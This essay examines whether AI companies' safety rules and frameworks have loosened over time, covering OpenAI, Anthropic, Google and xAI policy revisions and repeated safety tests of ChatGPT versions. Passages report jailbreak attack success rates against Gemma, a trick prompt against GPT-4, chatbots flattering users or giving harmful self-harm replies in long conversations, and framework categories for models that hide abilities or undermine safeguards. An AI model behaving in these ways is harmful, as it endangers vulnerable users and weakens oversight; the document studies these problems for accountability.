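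Elgan, a technology columnist, considers the teen version an admission of guilt. He argues that OpenAI knows which features cause addiction and attachment, can turn them off, and leaves them on for adults because they make money. This goes too far for some of the restrictions, because adults may reasonably want to read about violence or write a romance, and a company can allow that without believing it harms them. The argument is more convincing for the ban on the chatbot claiming to be conscious, since an adult gains little from being misled about that. Elgan himself finds the teen version only slightly stricter than the adult one on suicide and self-harm.

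On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced stricter rules on violence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if their questions look harmless. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", even if the detail is available elsewhere online.

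By contrast, in 2024 OpenAI told its model to provide information that was "generally easy to find online", even in its rule on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The new limits deliberately allow some over-refusal. A historian or crime reporter will sometimes lose a useful answer, but somebody planning an attack has to do more of the research alone.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence against others, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The company has therefore accepted that ending a conversation is sometimes safer. In October 2025 it still told its models never to end one when a person was talking about harming themselves. There is reason to treat the two cases differently, because a suicidal person may need company, while someone who plans to hurt others may use the conversation to prepare. But in both cases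 the user may need another person to know what is happening.

### What came before each change

Barkett and colleagues' timing test compares each change with the events around it. The table applies it to the main changes.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI tells models not to quit conversations about distress | Disputed | Openness about how models should behave | GPT-4o launched five days later |
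| February 2025 | OpenAI moves the self-harm ban and allows erotica in some contexts | Little change on self-harm, looser on erotica | Intellectual freedom and customisation | New US administration in January |
| July 2025 | xAI encourages "politically incorrect" claims | Looser | Bias in Grok's sources | Launch of Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | Meta deletes passages on romance with children | Tighter | The passages were errors | Questions from Reuters |
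| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI plans erotica for adults | Looser, later shelved | Adults' freedom | Worry about losing users |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI widens its self-harm rule | Tighter | Users' well-being | Amended Raine complaint five days earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Tighter | Questions about effects on teenagers | Lawsuits and a bill in the US Senate |
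| December 2025 | OpenAI adds rules for under-18s | Tighter | Teenagers' developmental needs | Lawsuits, and the launch of GPT-5.2 |
| January 2026 | xAI restricts edits to photos of real people | Tighter | Preventing sexual images without consent | Investigations in several countries |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches a teen version of ChatGPT | Tighter | Protection suited to teenagers | States' trial of Meta over young users |
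| October 2026 | OpenAI limits detail on weapons and attacks | Tighter | Preventing violence | New lawsuits two weeks earlier |

Companies mostly tightened their rules after an outsider had exposed a problem or sued a company. If they had been learning mainly from their own data, they would presumably have made more of these changes before reporters and lawyers got involved. The clearest cases of loosening, at xAI and in OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, came close to a product launch or a push for growth. Barkett and colleagues would treat that timing as evidence against learning. These cases don't support drift, though, because Musk and Altman both publicised what they were doing.

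The test is weak when events are this frequent. If a notable lawsuit, launch or hearing takes place every two weeks, every change falls within a week of one. The October 2026 limits on violence are an example. Tech Justice Law (2026) had filed three new suits against OpenAI on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI was also defending itself over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The shooting suit is closer to the new limits in subject, though the October suits are closer in time, and work on the limits may have begun before either.

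OpenAI's revision of 27 October 2025 came five days after the amended complaint added a section on the Model Spec. The company must have started this work earlier, because it had already released a model update on the same subject on 3 October, with advice from mental health experts. The original lawsuit of August and the reports of delusional users that OpenAI had been receiving since March are more plausible influences than the amended complaint.

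The table also leaves out small edits, which the theory of drift is mostly about. In February 2025 OpenAI said that it would stop publishing a blog post for every update to the Model Spec, although it would keep each version in a public archive. Its note on the August 2026 revision ends with "a few other small changes". To find out whether the minor edits tend in one direction, somebody would have to compare every version line by line, as Zhu did with safety frameworks.

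### The gap between rules and behaviour

A company may change its product before it changes its written rules, as OpenAI did in October 2025, or publish rules that it has not yet used in training, as OpenAI did in May 2024. In both cases, the date on the document is not the date when users began to get different answers.

A model's behaviour can also change when its written rules do not, so comparing versions of OpenAI's Model Spec will not reveal every change. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's replies, but OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged more content as a possible problem.

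OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise its approach. Written rules let people criticise a company for breaking them, and researchers have started to check whether models follow them. In *SpecEval* (2025), one model answers prompts based on its developer's published specification, and another model judges whether the answers comply. This can reveal a chatbot that falls short of its current rules. But if a company loosens a rule and the product together, the chatbot may still pass, so a test for erosion also has to judge new models by the old rules.

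## Changes to the companies' frameworks for severe risks

Safety frameworks cover rarer and much larger harms than content rules do, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. Under its framework, a company promises not to release a model with a specified dangerous capability unless certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis from the research centre GovAI. A company can loosen its framework by raising the threshold at which safeguards are required, by requiring weaker safeguards, or by changing what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready.

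### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk, both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version on 15 April 2025. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no practical part in the work, and now allows the release of a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

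Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the earlier promise to release nothing above medium risk. OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if safeguards brought its rating down to medium, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But in 2023 OpenAI planned to rerun the same tests with the safeguards added. Now an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

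The revision tightened some clauses and loosened others.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A tracked risk with a release limit | Left to content rules and usage policies | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | A tracked risk with a release limit | A subject for research, with no set threshold | Looser |
| "High" biological risk | The model helps a novice make a known threat, or an expert make a new one | The model helps a novice make a known threat | Looser |
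| "Critical" hacking risk | The model can break into all software without human help | The model can break into many well-defended critical systems without human help | Stricter |
| Models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards | No separate category | Two new subjects for research | More scrutiny |
| Versions specially trained for misuse | OpenAI will test them | OpenAI will match its tests to attackers' likely access | Looser |

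In its change log, OpenAI describes its new approach to testing as "more detail". An outsider who relied on the log would not learn that OpenAI had narrowed a promise, a pattern Zhu found across the industry. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since people who cannot retrain a model cannot make a specially trained version of it. It still promises to test specially trained versions when it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

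OpenAI gave fuller reasons for dropping the nuclear and persuasion categories. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and scarce material, so the company argued that nobody could study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions on the subject. It said persuasion needed society-wide solutions and did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

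OpenAI's argument for no longer tracking persuasion is weaker. In 2023 it had warned that a highly persuasive model "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", and in 2025 it did not say that this had become less likely. Instead, it adopted new criteria that require a tracked risk to be measurable and its harm to be either immediate or irreversible. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework therefore covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. A slow change in what millions of people believe would be hard to fit into such a framework. Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began releasing the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, though nothing suggests that the old persuasion tests would have detected the flattery.

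One addition guards against a moving baseline. OpenAI now measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools people had in 2021.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

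The last condition stops OpenAI's safeguards from becoming the weakest in the industry, but it still allows them to weaken considerably. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the company with the weakest safeguards releases a dangerous model. If the other two have clauses like OpenAI's, both could drop to 4, and each could argue that it was adding little to an existing danger. The typical standard would fall by about half without any company breaking a rule.

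Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined what the framework obliges OpenAI to do, distinguishing what it demands from what it only requests, encourages or allows. They concluded that it requests tests for a small minority of AI risks, demands none, and does not guarantee the time, money or independence to carry them out. It also allows the chief executive to decide alone to release more dangerous models, especially if rivals do so. They also classified oversight by the board's safety committee as a request.

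Their reading is harsh, since OpenAI states that every model the framework covers will go through its automated tests before release. A stronger criticism is that OpenAI wrote this promise, judges whether it has kept it and can rewrite it. They also cite OpenAI's o1 model as evidence about the revision, but OpenAI released it in 2024 with a medium rating for persuasion, which the old framework, then still in force, explicitly permitted.

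The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favorable. It found the new text clearer, and much better on the danger that a model might act against OpenAI's wishes while staff were using it internally, but noted that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

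### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI principles were a general statement of ethics, not a safety framework, but they contained a firmer promise than most frameworks do. Google adopted them in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

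Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that there was a global competition to lead in it. They wanted democracies to lead, and they wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on goals including national security. Google replaced the list with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights.

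Google's reasons are coherent, and someone who worries about authoritarian governments could sincerely hold them. They support helping with defence, but Google had already allowed itself to do military work that did not involve weapons. They don't explain why it needed to drop the ban on surveillance that violates international norms. Human Rights Watch argued that the reversal showed why voluntary principles could not replace binding law.

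Other companies had made similar changes. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November.

### Anthropic's early revisions

When Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, it also listed where it had fallen short of the first version (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, and had not designed one set to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

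The order of events is the same as in NASA's O-ring reviews. Unlike NASA, Anthropic published its shortfalls, and it gave a reason for its revision besides the lack of harm. It said the three-month deadline had made staff test often rather than thoroughly. This could well be true, but an organisation that had begun to drift would also sincerely believe it. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

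On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change to ASL-3, its next level of safeguards. ASL-3 included protection against theft of a model's weights, but it would no longer cover theft by employees with access to the systems that handle them. Eight days later, the company launched Claude Opus 4 and put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that people were more likely to do this by tricking the filters than by stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

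### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the company could not protect a model's weights well enough, it would pause training of any equally capable model. In the worst case, it would withdraw a model or delete its weights.

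The 24 February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two sets of measures. Anthropic will carry out the first set whatever its rivals do, including keeping its ASL-3 safeguards. The second is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. In this version, security against theft by foreign governments moved from the company's own requirements to the recommendations.

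Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, which is when production pressure would be greatest.

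The company's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not determine whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. It said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

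Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would do the same if the company released the model anyway. They also think Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly without giving up much, for example by promising a minimum number of safety staff. After studying the policy, they became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, no existing safeguard had become weaker, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

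That defends candour well, but a company can be candid about its limits and still accept them too quickly. Many people had thought the old pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to crossing. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

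This looks like moving a limit because the product has reached it. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it did not think the policy required one. The new policy also requires regular reports on that danger, so Anthropic still has to do much of the work that the removed threshold was supposed to trigger.

Several clauses opened Anthropic to more scrutiny. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some models that only its staff use. If it justifies going ahead by citing the risks that rivals already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must both approve. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them.

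### Anthropic's later changes

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause in situations the policy did not list, and it gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and it is unclear whether the new threshold is easier or harder for a model to reach. Before, a model had to "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Now damage comparable to Covid-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists.

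The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), narrowed the threshold for AI research. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other causes slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress level, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress. Anthropic also stopped promising complete Risk Reports to all regular staff. It now promises them to at least 200 people, and lightly edited copies to the rest. In return, it must disclose whenever it has cut something from the public version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

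On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

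The announcement is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic had redefined the threshold to avoid ever crossing it. It also supports one argument for the rewrite. Under the old rules, the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced costly measures or a pause.

But the consequences of crossing the threshold are now milder. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed at least security against theft by foreign governments. Anthropic now plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its important development work, and have an outside expert review its Risk Reports. It has made some progress on these plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for attacking its own filters, nearly three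 months early. The company also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Seven volunteers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The indicators covered risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, control of highly advanced AI, governance and openness. Most of the graders were academics, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. They used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June.

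Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The panel found that these three companies and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger points. It called this "moving goalposts" and said the practice had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) summarised the main complaint of the previous edition, which was that companies carried out their promises unevenly.

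The institute is not neutral, as it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral, the French developer that came last, complained that the method penalised companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls.

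These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding on pledges, which anyone can check against the texts. Anthropic did drop its pledge. "Weakened" is also fair for OpenAI because of its clause about rivals, but OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's overall grade did not change between the two editions, so a reader who followed only the grades would not have learned that it had dropped its pledge.

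The panel also noted improvements. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and models used only inside the company. Manipulation overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped.

### Choice, learning and a moving norm

Barkett and colleagues' timing test works best for Google, where the evidence is consistent with a deliberate choice. Google deleted its list of banned uses two weeks after a new American administration took office. It named global competition among its reasons and cited no new evidence that the banned uses were safer than it had thought.

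The test is inconclusive for OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, the company published its revision right before it released its o3 model. The launch makes the dates harder to interpret, and the revision's mix of stricter and looser clauses doesn't resolve the question.

Anthropic's rewrite looks much more like a deliberate choice than unnoticed drift. The company announced it, cited competition as a reason and explained what it was giving up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, said the biggest change was the move away from the implied promise to pause. Anthropic had also learned how unclear its thresholds were and how slowly governments would act. The dates cannot show which reason was decisive, because all had been building up for two years. Anthropic is less likely to have simply given in to political pressure, since Axios reported that the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk at about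 the same time for refusing some military uses.

A series of decisions can move a norm further than anyone proposed at the start, even if each is made openly. Williams and Freund traced how Anthropic's exception for rivals' behaviour had grown.

| Version | When rivals' behaviour could excuse weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
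| October 2024 | When another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | By default, since Anthropic commits to the stronger safeguards only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals have them too |

Barkett and colleagues predicted that clauses like this would become entrenched if standards were drifting. The prediction came true, but a company that deliberately chose to keep up with its rivals would have written the same clauses.

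Companies also borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic for the format of its internal reports and Meta for some of its criteria. This borrowing can spread exceptions as well as good ideas. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its Risk Reports. A company that did this could truthfully say it was following the practice of the company with the highest safety grade.

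## Repeated tests of the same product over time

Researchers can give successive versions of a product the same prompts and compare the replies to check whether it has become less safe, regardless of what the company promises in its documents.

A fair comparison uses the same settings and grading each time, and tries each prompt several times, because a model may answer a question once and refuse it the next time. It also needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Suppose an old version refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones, while its successor refuses 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones. The new version is just as safe and more useful, but someone who counted only total refusals would see a fall from 120 to 100 and might mistake it for a loosening of safety norms.

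Refusals can also distort a score for harm. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of eight model releases, newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. The study's scale put refusals in its least harmful category, so the Claude models scored well partly because they refused so often. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that counting every non-refusal as harmful had the opposite effect, making harmful replies look at least twice as common as they were.

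That study used software to develop new attack prompts against four generations of Gemma, Google's downloadable models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. These differences are suggestive at best, because each model had only three runs. An attack developed against one generation worked on another at most 7.9% of the time, so a fixed set of old attacks would make almost any new model look safe. A good study would use both a fixed set of prompts and new attacks.

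*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measured how often models refused harmless requests (over-refusal) and complied with harmful ones, and found little change within model families. On one test about demographic groups, over-refusal rose from 6.62% in Meta's Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. People can still download these old models, which makes them much easier to compare than past versions of ChatGPT.

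### The first comparisons of ChatGPT's versions

*ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same language tests every day and every month. A few months after that project began, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the first well-known comparison to include safety. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 100 sensitive questions, which the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every reply by hand.

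GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. It also resisted a popular trick prompt better in June, answering 31% of the questions, down from 78% in March. GPT-3.5 went from answering 2% of the plain questions to 8%, but that is a difference of only six answers and could be chance.

The study had no matching set of harmless questions, so it cannot establish how much of GPT-4's improvement on dangerous questions came from a general reluctance to answer. In another of its tests, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June. That drop may reflect general reluctance, or OpenAI may have wanted the model to stop giving opinions.

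Critics focused on the tests of ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the study had mistaken changes in behaviour for a loss of skill. The study's first version tested the models only on prime numbers, and GPT-4's measured accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% because the June model called almost every number composite. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

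The programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. These mistakes show how easily a test can measure something other than what its name suggests, but they don't undermine the hand-labelled safety results.

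### A perfect score for self-harm

A company can use the same test on every version of a product and still miss a serious fault. The Raine complaint compares two scores for GPT-4o from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model). According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges.

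The lawyers accuse OpenAI of having "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores". The two numbers alone don't support that charge, because the tests probably differed in more than length. OpenAI's newer test set, the Production Benchmarks, consists of cases that its existing models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), these are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already misbehaved. If the 73.5% comes from this set, it is a poor measure of how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use.

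The complaint that a perfect score gave false comfort is still right. OpenAI itself says its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could barely distinguish a good model from a better one.

Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real risk may be greater because safeguards can weaken as a conversation continues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that sustained pressure exposed failures that single prompts had missed, although it used only two harmful requests. Existing multi-turn tests commonly last three to ten turns, according to the paper, while Adam Raine was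 sending ChatGPT hundreds of messages a day.

### Did GPT-5 make ChatGPT safer?

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o, the model it had replaced. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, the center sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Patient Safety Learning reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52. For example, GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o refused to write.

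By contrast, the Stanford psychiatrists who found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems were working with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Common Sense Media (2025) said the leading chatbots had recently improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content, but still judged them unsafe for teenagers' mental health support. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that the chatbots' guardrails weakened in longer conversations.

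The two groups tested different abilities. Many of the Center's prompts seem to have asked for harmful material outright, so a model did well if it withheld it. The psychiatrists tested whether a chatbot would notice that a teenager was unwell and respond helpfully. GPT-5 could therefore have become better at noticing distress while also becoming more willing to write a disturbing story.

OpenAI had also changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5, which used "safe completion" to give whatever help is safe instead of refusing outright. The Center argued that this prevented unsafe replies less effectively, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). The Center also objected that GPT-5 was more likely to keep risky conversations going, but under OpenAI's written rules, the model should not abandon a distressed person. A supportive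 reply that ends with a question could therefore lower the model's score in one test and raise it in another.

The Center's result is also less certain than the headlines implied. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance would produce a gap of 11 or more about 15% of the time. Both models received the same prompts, so comparing their answers prompt by prompt would be more informative. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October, 11 days before the findings appeared, so if the Center ran its tests before then, it tested a version that most users no longer had by publication.

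OpenAI's own tests suggest that this update made a large difference. The company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares it with the version of 15 August. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, from 50.7% to 97.6% on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions.

OpenAI did well to run its new tests on the old version too, but it had built them around cases that existing models handled badly, which puts an old model at a disadvantage. If someone chooses 100 questions partly because a student got them wrong, almost any other student will look better. This probably doesn't explain all of a 65-percentage-point gain, but it could explain some of it.

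### Gains and relapses since GPT-5

GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025, while OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT warmer. Unacceptable replies about psychosis and mania rose from 5.6% to 11.7%, and unacceptable replies about attachment rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI called these slight regressions. GPT-5.1 was still much better than the August version of GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the most useful public series of results, from one set of tests on six versions of ChatGPT. The table shows some of these scores, converted to the percentage of replies that broke OpenAI's rules. Sol and Luna are the two models OpenAI released in August.

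| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 15.4 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 18.4 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Help with violence | 9.9 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Gore | 18.8 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 23.5 | 13.5 |
| Sexual content | 11.2 | 16.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
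| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

These tests use deliberately hard cases and leave out the finished product's safety filters, so the percentages are far higher than in everyday use.

Whether Sol looks better or worse at following the self-harm rules depends on which model it is compared with. In conversations with simulated users, it broke those rules three times as often as the June update, a statistically significant increase, but about half as often as GPT-5.3 Instant. Reporting only one of these comparisons would be misleading.

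OpenAI released Sol anyway, partly because it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm during trials with real users. It had given the same reason in its March *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), after that model did worse than GPT-5.2 on self-harm. OpenAI promised in its March, May and August cards to "investigate the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing".

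One innocent explanation for these disparities is that the offline tests use extreme cases that real users seldom produce. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its A/B tests on sensitive conversations have "wide error bars", so an A/B test that finds no problem is weak grounds for overriding a significant offline result. Three launches with the same unexplained disagreement between the tests look a little like the O-ring reviews, although the improvement between March and June shows that OpenAI had not simply accepted the problem.

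OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) shows the clearest sign of a moving baseline. On prompts that sought sexual content involving minors, the rate of unacceptable replies more than doubled over four versions, rising with every release from 7.6% in GPT-5.1 to 9.2%, 15.5% and then 19.0% in GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested only the last increase for statistical significance and found it was not significant, so it described the two latest models as comparable.

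The rise looks more like a side effect of other changes than a deliberate relaxation of the rules, because OpenAI bans this content outright. OpenAI said, for instance, that GPT-5.3 reduced unnecessary caveats and "dead ends", and training a model to refuse less can weaken refusals that should stay. The company seems to have noticed the problem. In the August series, the rate fell from 17.1% in the original GPT-5.5 to 0.9% after the May update, then rose to 7.8% in Sol.

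OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test while refusing fewer harmless requests. A fair comparison should check for both. However, Sol had done worse than the June update on several subjects, so beating Sol doesn't show that Astra regained June's standard.

### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI also published its first estimates of how many users might be in danger. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, these rates would mean roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

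We cannot tell from the estimates of users in distress how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some would have been ill without it, and some may have received good advice. The rates could also rise because more troubled people came to trust the product. The rate of bad replies to such people is more relevant for judging a new version. OpenAI said its October update had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%, as Becker's Behavioral Health also reported. The later system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 compare the quality of replies but do not update the estimates of users in distress.

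### Which harms have become more common

Across these tests, ChatGPT improved most on delusions and mania. It also got better at refusing to help with violence and, despite some relapses, at handling self-harm. Its results on sexual content and gore got worse until May 2026 and then partly recovered. Its results on emotional reliance improved greatly in October 2025 but have slipped several times since. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main voice model, unacceptable replies about emotional reliance also rose from 12% to 18%, while those about self-harm fell from 11% to 4%, according to figures OpenAI published.

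Sycophancy is harder to track over time. OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, but neither the GPT-5.5 system card nor the August 2026 one includes a sycophancy test. The omission is surprising because sycophancy had forced OpenAI to withdraw an update the year before, though the company may still test for it internally.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which chooses the tests, writes the rules and grades the replies with other models. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparisons on versions that OpenAI has withdrawn or never offered as a fixed copy, such as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

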